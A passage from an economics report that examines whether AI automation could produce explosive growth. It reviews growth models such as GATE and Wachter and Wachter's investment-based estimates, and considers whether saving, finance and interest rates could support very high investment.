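Whether the acceleration continues depends on how much each increase in research raises TFP. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Bloom and his coauthors' estimates imply a return on research of about 0.32, meaning that 1 percent more research eventually raises TFP by 0.32 percent. At that rate, doubling research would eventually raise TFP by about 25 percent.

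Growth keeps accelerating if doubling both capital and research more than doubles output. In a fully automated economy (Y = AK), doubling capital doubles output and doubling research adds another 25 percent, so output rises to 2.5 times its old level. The economy can then more than double its capital and research again. If AI automates only research, capital keeps its present weight in production of about 0.35. Doubling capital and research then raises output by only about 60 percent, and the feedback fades. Growth keeps accelerating if capital's weight is above 0.68, which is well below its weight of 1 under full automation.

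The Foundation for American Innovation expects the return of 0.32 to fall toward zero as research expands, unless a major technological breakthrough occurs. Estimates from other data are higher. Trammell and Korinek cite a figure of about 0.6, which allows for the decline in researchers' average ability as research has expanded. The return may be about 5 for computer chips and appears to exceed 1 for software. These industry figures may be too high, because each industry also benefits from research done elsewhere.

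### How the models differ

Trammell and Korinek classify growth models by what AI automates, and the table simplifies their results. In most of these cases technology keeps improving. Hyperbolic growth accelerates so quickly that output in the equations becomes infinite at a definite date, which economists call a singularity. Real output can't become infinite, so the equations must stop applying before then.

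| What AI automates | Condition | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Natural resources don't limit output | The growth rate itself grows exponentially |
| Production | Natural resources keep a fixed share of income | Faster than today, but constant |
| Research | The return on research is below 1 | Faster than today, but constant |
| Research | The return on research is above 1 | Hyperbolic |
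| Research | Much of the work must be done in sequence | Faster than today, but limited |
| Research | New inventions quickly make old ones unprofitable | Faster or slower than today |
| Production and research | Most cases | Hyperbolic |

Automating production leads to much faster growth under almost any standard assumptions. The effect of automating research alone depends more on the assumptions. If experiments must be done one after another, a million extra researchers may not finish them much sooner. And if inventions become obsolete too quickly to earn back their cost, companies have less reason to pay for research.

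Automating research alone may also do little for growth when the return to research is low. If that return is one-third, automating research would raise long-run growth only from one-third to one-half of the population growth rate. The effect could still be large if automated researchers soon worked out how to automate production.

### Two recent models of the feedback

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models a feedback loop between production and automation that doesn't need a separate research sector. Production creates data, such as records of how people handle legal cases or customer calls. Developers use the data to train AI systems to do those tasks better. Companies then automate more tasks, produce more and collect more data.

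With a fixed capital stock, automation is slow. Machines may eventually take over almost all tasks, but each halving of the share left to people takes longer than the last. AI could do many of the remaining tasks, but at a higher cost than people. The capital stock may be roughly fixed over the next few years if suppliers can't expand computing capacity quickly.

When the economy can also accumulate capital, output becomes infinite in finite time, even if extra data becomes much less useful and capital wears out quickly. Data doesn't wear out, so A keeps rising as output grows, and even a weak link between output and A is enough to produce this result.

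A singularity in finite time can still be far off. In an economy that invests 30 percent of GDP, with 5 percent depreciation and an initial capital-output ratio of 3.5, growth reaches 30 percent a year after about 12 years if A rises by 0.5 percent for each 1 percent rise in output. If A rises by only 0.1 percent, it takes about 125 years. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of how useful data is. The singularity result therefore helps little in judging a forecast for the 2030s unless somebody measures how much A rises with output.

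The second model addresses the Foundation for American Innovation's objection that increasing returns in one industry may not spread to the whole economy. A better way to make pizza, for example, doesn't necessarily help anyone make hamburgers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one can make research in others more productive, as when better chips help software researchers. Higher output also funds more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

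In one simulation based on trends in AI progress, having AI take over all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change this result if automation advances quickly enough.

Different kinds of feedback need very different amounts of investment. Better software gets more work from existing chips, while producing more chips requires new factories, data centers and power plants. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates the chance that each kind alone could keep AI progress accelerating at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production, which probably needs the most investment.

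These probabilities are judgments based on thin evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two measurements that researchers still need to make. One is whether the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds once higher output also pays for more research. The other is the return on research when an economy is not growing at a steady rate. The existing estimates come mostly from decades of fairly steady growth, which is very different from explosive growth.

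### The case for explosive growth

Those who expect explosive growth can point to the long acceleration of growth in the past, when more output fed more people and more people had more ideas. The acceleration ended when families in richer countries began having fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that dependence on human population growth also explains why growth at the technological frontier has been slow, since populations can't grow much faster than about 3 percent a year. AI workers would restore the old feedback, because a country can use its output to build more of them. The argument assumes that the number of people having ideas drives long-run growth. If good institutions matter more, adding AI workers may raise growth less.

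The next step is that machines can do everything people do. Trammell and Korinek argue that humans have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that match all of them could also do any new jobs that appear. These machines could be expensive at first, because replacing workers eventually becomes profitable as long as wages keep rising and the price of a robot doesn't. That would bring full automation at some point, but explosive growth within a decade or two also requires AI workers, including robots, to become cheap quickly.

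Once the new workers are cheap, ordinary investment rates are enough. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years between investing and having the workers would lower growth only slightly. This step assumes that people keep saving at least as much as they do now, that builders can keep up with orders, and that no essential task still requires people.

In a fully automated economy, even the low return to research of 0.32 is more than enough to make growth accelerate, and the return could fall a long way before the acceleration stopped. This assumes that a relationship measured in a slowly growing economy still holds when research effort is thousands of times larger.

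Governments might try to prevent explosive growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu think they would have strong reasons not to, since a country that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and Britain had dropped these restrictions by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that regulation blocks explosive growth at between 10 and 33 percent. The estimate assumes that AI would be about as hard to control as those machines, but advanced AI now depends on large data centers that are difficult to hide.

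Erdil and Besiroglu consider it about as likely as not that widespread automation and explosive growth will occur by 2100. They warn against much confidence in that estimate because it applies growth models to conditions far outside those in which anyone has tested them.

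## Two models that link AI investment to growth

If AI workers become cheap, ordinary investment rates could support very fast growth. Two models address how much people would choose to invest in AI, and what their current spending implies about the growth they expect. GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, uses assumptions about how AI automates work to calculate how much investment would be worthwhile. Wachter and Wachter calculate how much growth would justify the capital spending of five technology companies.

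In GATE, the best amount for the world to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about 65 times what the five companies spent that year. Wachter and Wachter, by contrast, assume that the companies are investing the right amount.

### How GATE works

GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment instead of taking it as an input. GATE covers the whole world economy, starting with output of $110 trillion a year. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three modules.

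The AI development module turns money into computing power. The money can buy chips or fund research on better chips or software. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while a better chip design helps only with chips built afterwards. Research has steeply diminishing returns, so doubling the spending on it speeds up progress by only about 10 percent. Epoch AI combines computing power and software efficiency into one quantity, called effective compute.

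The automation module calculates how much work AI can do with a given amount of effective compute. Developers use some of the compute to train AI systems, and more training lets AI do more kinds of tasks. Above a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do all of them. Developers use the rest of the compute to run copies of the trained systems, which Epoch AI calls digital workers.

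In the macroeconomic module, digital workers, people and capital produce output, part of which pays for more chips and research. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks that AI can't yet do limit output, which economists call a Baumol effect. The table shows how strong this effect is under GATE's default settings, assuming that AI supplies unlimited labor for the automated tasks and the amount of other capital stays the same. The figures were calculated for this report from the paper's equations.

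| Share of tasks automated | Output if displaced workers find no other tasks | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 45 times |

With 30 percent of tasks automated, even unlimited AI labor can't raise output by more than 80 percent. But an 80 percent rise within three years would mean growth of almost 22 percent a year. Rapid partial automation can therefore produce very fast growth for a while.

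An imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output people consume and how much goes into each kind of investment. The planner wants to make people as well off as possible over the long run and knows in advance how AI will develop. Economists often use such a planner because competitive markets would lead to the same choices under ideal conditions, including that whoever pays for research receives all its benefits.

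### The cost of building quickly

The planner can't build everything at once, because expanding faster raises the cost of each unit. These adjustment costs represent shortages of parts, skilled workers and factory space. They rise much more steeply for computing than for other capital, since a new chip factory takes about two years to build and needs specialized equipment. The table shows the average cost per unit relative to its normal cost, calculated from GATE's default settings.

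| Capacity added in a year, relative to the existing stock | Ordinary capital | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 times | 1.3 times |
| 25% | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 1.25 times | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 1.5 times | 10 times |

These costs look too high in one respect, since the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has been more than doubling every year even as computing became cheaper. But that trend may be a poor guide to GATE, where investment would create far more demand for chips than chipmakers have ever had to meet.

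Users can also switch on three optional additions that slow the model down:

- The planner underestimates the benefits of research, as companies might when rivals can copy their discoveries.
- The planner is unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

### GATE's default results

Potlogea and Ho (2025), who worked on the model, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that world output grows by 23 percent in 2027 under the default settings. They also report that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and that it exceeds 30 percent when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of them. They consider the 2027 figure far too aggressive and extremely unlikely to come true.

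With all three additions included, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent around full automation. For these runs, Potlogea and Ho assumed that the planner sees only a tenth of the value of research spending and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks.

AI investment starts at $25 trillion, or about 24 percent of world output. An earlier announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), gave nearly $20 trillion, or 20 percent. At either level, the share of world output invested in AI alone would roughly match the share of US output now invested in everything. The spending would come years before most of the benefits.

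The technical paper puts the world's saving rate at about 27 percent. If ordinary investment stayed at that level, total investment would be about half of world output, a larger share than China or Singapore reached in any year. The total in GATE is lower because the model's planner diverts money from ordinary capital to computing.

That diversion helps explain how growth could reach 23 percent so early. The model starts with $450 trillion of ordinary capital, a capital-output ratio of 4.1, and a depreciation rate of 6.5 percent. If output grew 23 percent a year, keeping that ratio constant would require investing about 120 percent of output. Output in GATE must therefore grow much faster than the stock of buildings and machines, with digital workers accounting for the rest of the growth.

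### Does the world invest too little in AI?

The planner invests so much because full automation would let AI do work worth about $50 trillion a year, which is what workers around the world earn. Bringing full automation forward by six months would therefore be worth roughly $25 trillion, ignoring the cost of running the AI systems. Potlogea and Ho conclude that current investment may well be too low, rather than too high as people who call it a bubble believe.

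Potlogea and Ho also ask why nobody invests that much. One possible reason is that companies expect rivals to gain from their research, but making the model's planner underestimate the value of research hardly changes the initial investment. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go lowers that investment to about 15 percent of world output, still more than $16 trillion. Investors might also fear regulation or special taxes on AI profits, or doubt that robots will become cheap. Potlogea and Ho allow that investors may see something important that the model leaves out, and say they can't identify the main cause of the gap.

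A gap this large is at least as much evidence that the model is wrong as that investors are. When Epoch AI released GATE, it cited the initial investment of 20 percent of world output as an example of an unrealistic result, explaining that digital workers in the model can replace people in every task, including physical work, without robots or other equipment. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho treated a similar number as some evidence that the world invests too little. The earlier explanation is more convincing, because if many tasks require expensive robots, full automation costs more and arrives later, and the best amount to invest today is smaller.

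### Outside reviews of GATE

Epoch AI asked the economist Ben Golub and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for detailed reviews. The economic review, which Epoch AI published alongside the model, calls GATE an impressive achievement and singles out its distinction between software and hardware improvements. Greenblatt thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how the income from automation pays for more chip factories.

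The economic review mainly criticizes the model for using one fixed number to describe how AI and people work together. An AI system that does routine work makes experienced staff more valuable, but a later system might replace or even manage them. Letting the number change over time could alter the model's main results. The review also questions whether companies do too little AI research. Research benefits people who didn't pay for it, but AI also creates risks that its developers don't bear, and companies racing for a monopoly may spend too much.

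Before discussing the model in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of 23 percent growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that output would have to rise at that pace on average across the whole economy, including mining by hand and low-skilled cleaning. They thought the link between computing power and automation mattered most and that Epoch AI had done too little to justify its shape. They also objected that the model gives every pair of tasks the same elasticity of substitution, which makes trimming hedges as good a substitute for driving a bus as for any other job.

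Benzell and Fradkin could not tell where the model's starting share of automated tasks, about 10 percent, came from. The technical paper explains that Epoch AI chose the share that makes spending on computing in the model match actual spending. The model therefore fits today's investment only if the planner considers nothing beyond AI's present abilities. When the planner also takes the future into account, investment rises about a hundredfold.

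GATE also omits many obstacles to growth outside the economics of production. *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that it ignores regulatory, legal and social frictions, which would matter most if AI progress were gradual. But the model also leaves out technological progress outside AI, and including it would make growth faster.

Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that the results are not its forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. Some odd results may be errors in the calculation. The model has more than forty parameters, and the optional additions can make it especially unstable, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*.

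### From spending to expected growth

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, use revealed preference, which infers what people believe from what they do, so they don't have to assume how AI automates work. If a company spends a billion dollars on data centers, it presumably expects to earn at least enough to cover the cost.

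Wachter and Wachter's model divides the American economy into an AI sector and everything else. Owners of capital receive a third of output in both. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that investors want a 15 percent return on top of that, so each dollar of AI capital must earn 40 cents a year. If AI becomes more productive, capital earns more than that, and companies keep building until the return falls back to 40 cents. In this model, if productivity doubles, companies want exactly twice as much AI capital.

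The calibration works backwards from the five companies' spending:

1. In 2022, before the boom, they spent $155 billion. If that only replaced equipment that wore out, they owned four times as much, or $620 billion.
2. Their actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion.
3. Suppose they want m times as much capital as before. They spend $155 billion on replacements in the first year and $620 billion × (m − 1) on expansion. In each of the next three years, they replace a quarter of the larger stock.
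4. The total matches their spending if m is about 2.7.

The companies are therefore behaving as if the AI sector's productivity had risen 2.7-fold. Their capital grows from $620 billion to about $1,670 billion, and more than half of the spending goes on replacements.

The result depends on when the money is spent and how long the equipment lasts. The calculation assumes the whole expansion happens in the first year, but three-quarters of the money is for 2026 and 2027. Counting the spending in the year it occurs gives a capital stock about 3.5 times the original, because less of the equipment has had time to wear out. If AI capital depreciates by only 15 percent a year, Wachter and Wachter get a rise of 2.2 times. A reasonable range is therefore two to four times.

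### Three scenarios

An AI sector that becomes 2.7 times as productive adds only about 5 percent to GDP, because it started at about 3 percent of the economy. Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50 percent chance.

| | Moderate | Transformative | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further jumps in productivity | None | One | Two |
| Assumed probability | 25% | 50% | 25% |
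| AI-sector productivity, compared with before the boom | 2.7 times | 7.2 times | 19.5 times |
| Addition to GDP | 5% | 20% | 58% |
| AI sector's share of GDP | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| AI investment per year afterwards | $441 billion | $1,186 billion | $3,192 billion |

Only the first jump comes from the investment data. The 50 percent probabilities represent the greatest possible uncertainty, and nothing in the companies' spending supports them. Current investment therefore implies an addition of about 5 percent rather than 58 percent, which is less than one percentage point of growth a year between 2024 and 2030.

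That is much more than Acemoglu's estimate of 0.71 percent over ten years, but far less than some technology executives expect. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years. Wachter and Wachter also estimate the output of Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which they take to mean 300 million additional workers, each producing $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in all. Reaching that output would take about three further jumps in productivity, one more than in the singularity scenario.

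For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer the chance of further jumps from share prices. American companies in the S&P 500 index pay dividends of only about 1.1 percent of their market value. If investors want a return of about 8 percent after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. Wachter and Wachter attribute this growth to AI, which implies a 4 percent chance of another jump each year. The estimate is probably too high, because companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than the companies themselves.

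### Total investment in the singularity scenario

Wachter and Wachter report AI investment in dollars but not total investment as a share of GDP. The table shows this share for the singularity scenario, calculated from their equations. They assume that companies close a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year, and that output and investment outside the AI sector stay constant, and the table uses the same assumptions. AI capital at the start of 2029 is $2,966 billion, the amount they calculate companies would want.

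| Year | GDP growth from AI | AI investment | Total investment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | – | $0.2 trillion | 19.5% |
| 2029 | about 10% | $2.4 trillion | 25% |
| 2030 | about 21% | $3.9 trillion | 25% |
| 2031 | about 5% | $3.6 trillion | 23% |
| 2032 | about 3% | $3.5 trillion | 22% |
| After capital has adjusted | None | $3.2 trillion | 20% |

These rates leave out government investment, so they should be compared with the 19.5 percent in the first row, not the current American total of 21.8 percent. The investment rate rises by only about five percentage points at its peak, then falls back almost to where it started. If companies could build all the capital they wanted within a year, the rate would reach about 37 percent in 2029, roughly equal to the lowest of the East Asian economies' single-year peaks.

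Growth of 21 percent in 2030 would be enough for the fast-growth side to win the August 2026 bet. But in the model, that growth comes from a jump in productivity that requires no spending. Output in the AI sector rises by 93 percent as soon as the jump happens, before anyone installs new chips. By 2030, GDP is about 40 percent higher than without AI. It approaches the full 58 percent gain some years later, once companies have built the rest of the capital.

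Investment falls back afterwards because growth stops, so companies only have to replace what wears out, and because the capital share is fixed at a third. Since a dollar of AI capital must earn 40 cents and capital receives a third of output, each dollar of AI capital corresponds to $1.20 of output. The capital-output ratio in the AI sector is therefore about 0.85, and replacing a quarter of the capital each year takes about 21 percent of the sector's output. In the rest of the economy, capital lasts longer but the ratio is 2.8, so replacement takes about 19 percent. The overall investment rate therefore stays between about 19 and 21 percent, however large the AI sector becomes.

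Continued growth would require more investment. If the AI sector made up the whole economy and kept growing by 6.8 percent a year, the long-run rate that Wachter and Wachter derive from share prices, the required-investment formula gives about 27 percent of GDP. It gives about 35 percent for 15 percent growth and about 48 percent for 30 percent growth. These investment rates are high, but several East Asian economies reached 35 percent, and China and Singapore came close to 48 percent. The required rates are much lower than the earlier results for the American economy because the capital-output ratio is about 0.85 instead of 3.5. That low ratio follows from the assumed 15 percent return and rapid depreciation, and nobody has measured it in an economy run by AI.

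### The comparison with East Asia

Wachter and Wachter compare the AI boom with earlier periods of fast growth. They list the multiple by which output per person rose in each, citing data from the economic historian Angus Maddison, among other sources. Several of the multiples look too high. The last column gives estimates of them based on the growth rates earlier in the report, adjusted for population growth.

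| Economy and period | Multiple in Wachter and Wachter | Estimate from growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1945–70 | 10 | about 7 |
| South Korea, 1960–90 | 13 | about 7.5 |
| Taiwan, 1960–90 | 10 | about 7.5 |
| Singapore, 1965–90 | 8 | about 5 |
| China, 1990–2020 | 10 | about 9 |

The estimates are rough because some of the growth rates cover slightly different years, but they suggest that the middle column mistakenly uses total output instead of output per person for South Korea and Singapore. Growth of 8.9 percent a year multiplies total output by 13 in 30 years and by 8 in 25 years, which matches the multiples in that column. Output per person rose much less, because South Korea's population grew from about 25 million to 43 million in that period and Singapore's from 1.9 million to 3 million.

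Wachter and Wachter expect the AI sector's productivity to multiply by 7.2 in the 30 years after 2030, which they describe as slightly below the East Asian record. By lower estimates of that record, the two would be about equal. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that this compares one sector with whole economies. They expect AI to make GDP 3.3 times as large by 2050 in the singularity scenario, or 4.7 percent growth a year from 2024, and 30 percent larger in the moderate scenario, or about 1 percent a year. Ordinary growth would add to both, but even in the singularity scenario, growth would be slower than East Asia's over such a long period.

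### Bubbles and races

Spending shows what companies believe, and those beliefs can be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers turned out to need. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their estimates hold only if companies as a whole are not destroying value. If the productivity gains don't appear, they write, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

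They add that overbuilding doesn't rule out real gains. American railroads grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Owners later abandoned almost two-thirds of it, but only decades after the boom, when cars and highways had taken over much of the traffic. Output per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. This is a fair point about railroads, but it doesn't make investment a reliable guide to growth. The fiber-optic companies' spending also implied high expectations, and many of their investors lost money.

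A race between companies could lead to too much investment even if each one judged the technology correctly. If five companies each expect to win most of the same market and build enough to serve it, together they build several times what customers need. To test how much this matters, Wachter and Wachter repeated their calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity was 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that each company expects a large gain even on its own.

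This answers only part of the objection. A company that expects to take customers from its rivals also has a reason to build more, and the extra building shows up in the calculation as higher productivity. Oracle's productivity figure is three times Amazon's, although both can buy much the same chips. The difference more likely reflects Oracle's plans to catch up in cloud computing than a belief that AI will be three times as productive at Oracle. Wachter and Wachter also concede that if some companies fail, less capital will remain in use and GDP will grow less.

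Spending could also understate the true gain in productivity. Cautious managers may invest less than the technology justifies, and a company with a monopoly may hold back capacity to keep prices high. The data can't show which kind of error is larger.

### Whether investment creates the technology

The models differ in many ways, but most of the difference in investment comes from whether they assume that better AI has to be paid for. In GATE, it does. A task becomes automatable only after somebody has bought the chips and research needed to train a system that can do it. The planner therefore spends heavily before seeing much return, and spending more brings full automation sooner. In Wachter and Wachter's model, productivity jumps for reasons outside the model, and companies invest afterwards to make use of it. Nobody pays for the jumps, so even growth of 21 percent in a year doesn't require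 a record rate of investment.

Neither assumption fully fits the AI industry. The five companies' data centers serve today's customers, but developers also use them to train the next generation of models. Some of the money that Wachter and Wachter treat as a response to the last advance therefore pays for the next one. If further jumps depend on such spending, the chance of two more by 2030 rises or falls with investment instead of staying fixed at 25 percent, and reaching the singularity scenario costs more than the table above shows. But if advances come mostly from better software that runs on existing chips, Wachter and Wachter's model is closer to the truth, and very fast growth would need much less investment than GATE's planner chooses.

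## Whether saving and finance could support investment above historical highs

With today's capital-output ratio, growth of 10 percent a year would require the United States to invest about half of its GDP. Somebody has to pay for that. Saving is the part of income that households, companies and governments don't consume, and a country can invest only what it saves plus what it obtains from abroad:

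investment = domestic saving + capital from abroad

The United States saves about 18 percent of its GDP, and foreigners supply the other four points or so of its investment.

### What investing half of GDP would cost

If we leave foreign capital aside for now and count everything that households and government don't invest as consumption, an investment rate of 22 percent leaves 78 percent of GDP for consumption. Raising the rate to 50 percent would immediately cut consumption by 36 percent. By comparison, American household consumption fell by about 18 percent between 1929 and 1933.

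Growth then makes up the lost consumption. If output grows by 15 percent a year, consumption rises from 50 to 57.5 percent of the original GDP after one year, 66 percent after two and 76 percent after three, and regains its old level early in the fourth year. But growing 15 percent a year while investing 50 percent of GDP requires a capital-output ratio of 2.5. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the ratio stays at 3.5 and capital depreciates by 5 percent a year.

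| Investment rate | Immediate fall in consumption | Years to recover at 15% growth | Growth supported at a ratio of 3.5 | Years to recover at that growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 17% | 1.3 | 5% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 36% | 3.2 | 9.3% | 5.0 |
| 70% | 62% | 6.8 | 15% | 6.8 |

Investment can take a larger share of output without consumption falling if growth comes first. An economy already growing by 15 percent a year could hold consumption constant, invest all the extra output and reach an investment rate of 50 percent in about three years. At 2 percent growth, the same policy would take 22 years. Japan raised its investment rate from 17 percent in 1955 to 38.6 percent in 1970, but its output grew so much that the amount left for consumption roughly tripled. This is difficult with AI because much of the capital has to be in place before the fast growth begins.

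### How East Asian economies saved so much

China has shown that a large economy can save half of its output. Its national saving passed 50 percent of GDP around 2008, more than it invested, and it lent the difference abroad. Households saved over a third of their disposable income, partly because families had to pay for much of their own medical care, schooling and old age. Companies saved nearly as much as households did. State-owned companies paid the government no dividends from 1994 to 2007 and reinvested their profits instead. The central bank also capped the interest rate on deposits until 2015, in some years below inflation, which reduced savers' income and gave companies cheap loans.

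Singapore relied more on compulsory saving. Its Central Provident Fund, a state-run retirement scheme, collects a fixed share of wages from workers and employers. In 1984, when Singapore's investment rate peaked at 46 percent, they together paid in 50 percent of wages. The government also ran large budget surpluses. Until domestic saving had grown enough to fund the country's investment, foreign capital made up the difference, exceeding 10 percent of GDP in several years of the early 1970s.

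Japan attracted household savings with a post-office bank and tax-free interest on small deposits. South Korea borrowed heavily abroad in the 1960s and made it hard for households to get mortgages and consumer loans.

### What a rich democracy could copy

The United States would need another 28 percent of GDP to raise investment from 22 to 50 percent. Compulsory saving is the most practical measure to copy, and Australia already requires employers to pay 12 percent of wages into retirement accounts. American wages and salaries are about 43 percent of GDP, so Singapore's present contribution rate of 37 percent would bring in about 16 percent of GDP. Total saving would rise by less than that, because people would save less in other ways and retirees would withdraw money. Automation would also shrink the wages that fund the contributions.

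The government could borrow less. The US budget deficit is about 6 percent of GDP, or $1.9 trillion, according to Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). Closing it would add at most six points to national saving. Even if both measures worked perfectly, they would supply only 22 of the 28 points. They would also require higher taxes, spending cuts and large deductions from pay, all of which voters would feel years before they saw any benefit.

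Capping deposit rates would be harder. The United States did so until the 1980s, but savers moved their money into funds that the caps didn't cover. Technology companies can reinvest their profits without any new law, but the largest builders are already spending more than they earn. Reuters reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The 2026 total is still less than 1 percent of US GDP.

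### Why expected growth raises interest rates

People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now. Lenders must then offer them a higher return, and borrowers have to pay it. The standard relation uses the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation:

real interest rate = discount rate + (h × growth of consumption per person)

The discount rate measures impatience, and h, introduced in the section on automation, measures aversion to uneven consumption. With a discount rate of 1 percent and an h of 1, growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, close to the current American rate. Growth of 15 percent gives an interest rate of 16 percent, or 31 percent if h is 2.

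Such rates would stop most of today's investment projects, but AI capital might earn enough to pay them. In the Bank of England lecture *Transformative AI*, Korinek (2026) set the interest rate in a fully automated economy equal to the output from each dollar of capital minus depreciation. With a capital-output ratio of 3.5, the rate is 23.6 percent.

However, a higher interest rate may not increase saving much. It increases the reward for each dollar saved, but it also lets people reach a given level of wealth while saving less. In one common version of the theory, which *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) includes as a special case, the two effects cancel and saving doesn't change. Trammell and Korinek argue that this wouldn't prevent accelerating growth if capital kept becoming more productive. The return on capital would eventually rise high enough for people to save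 enough, unless their aversion to uneven consumption grew without limit as they became richer.

East Asia's experience doesn't fit the simple relation well. Its people could reasonably expect to be much richer in ten years, yet they saved more as growth sped up. Their spending may have lagged behind their incomes, and many could not easily borrow against future earnings.

### What bond markets imply

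In an online essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used interest rates to infer how much growth investors expected. Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly wrong. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), applies the same reasoning to the risk that AI causes human extinction, because people who doubt they will be alive also have little reason to save.

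Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent at the end of March. He called it the highest in at least two decades but far below the rate that 30 percent growth would imply. The 30-year rate was around 3 percent in August, according to Reuters. The 10-year real rate was 2.91 percent on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

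The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term rates to AI, mostly because it has raised expectations of growth. The strategists consider inflation and government deficits more important.

An interest rate of about 3 percent is also weaker evidence about small chances of much faster growth than it may seem. Suppose investors expect 2 percent growth for ten years, followed by twenty years of either 2 percent or 15 percent growth. The table applies the standard relation to this case, with a discount rate of 1 percent and an h of 1. All rates are logarithmic.

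| Chance of 15% growth | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| Certain | 11.7% |

A safe bond is worth most to its owner if growth stays slow, so its price depends largely on that outcome. Market interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth. But we can't use rates to tell whether investors see a 10 percent chance of it or none, because the difference would be 0.3 points, and a change in the budget deficit could easily move rates that much.

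Long-term interest rates have also fallen around releases of major AI models, which the simple relation doesn't predict. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Rates fell by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. Under the standard relation, this would mean that the average release reduced expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made an extreme outcome such as extinction seem less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations, including that AI moves wealth to people who save more or makes government debt safer. Their data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

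Looking at a single interest rate may be misleading. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. But the extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent, so financing risky projects such as data centers would still be expensive.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that when AI takes over people's work, each household receives a share of the resulting income in proportion to its capital. Households therefore save more beforehand to secure a larger share, but because they all do so, none gets ahead. The extra capital lowers the return from production, but lenders demand higher interest because lending money instead of owning capital means giving up a claim on AI income.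 In the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. High interest rates can therefore accompany more saving, although judging by today's rates, few people seem to be saving for this reason yet.

### Who saves the income from automation

Automation moves income from workers to owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income save a larger share of their income than people who live on wages, so this shift could raise national saving even if nobody changed their habits. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo found that automation also raises the return on wealth and makes wealth more unequal. Their research supplied the capital supply curve in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios.

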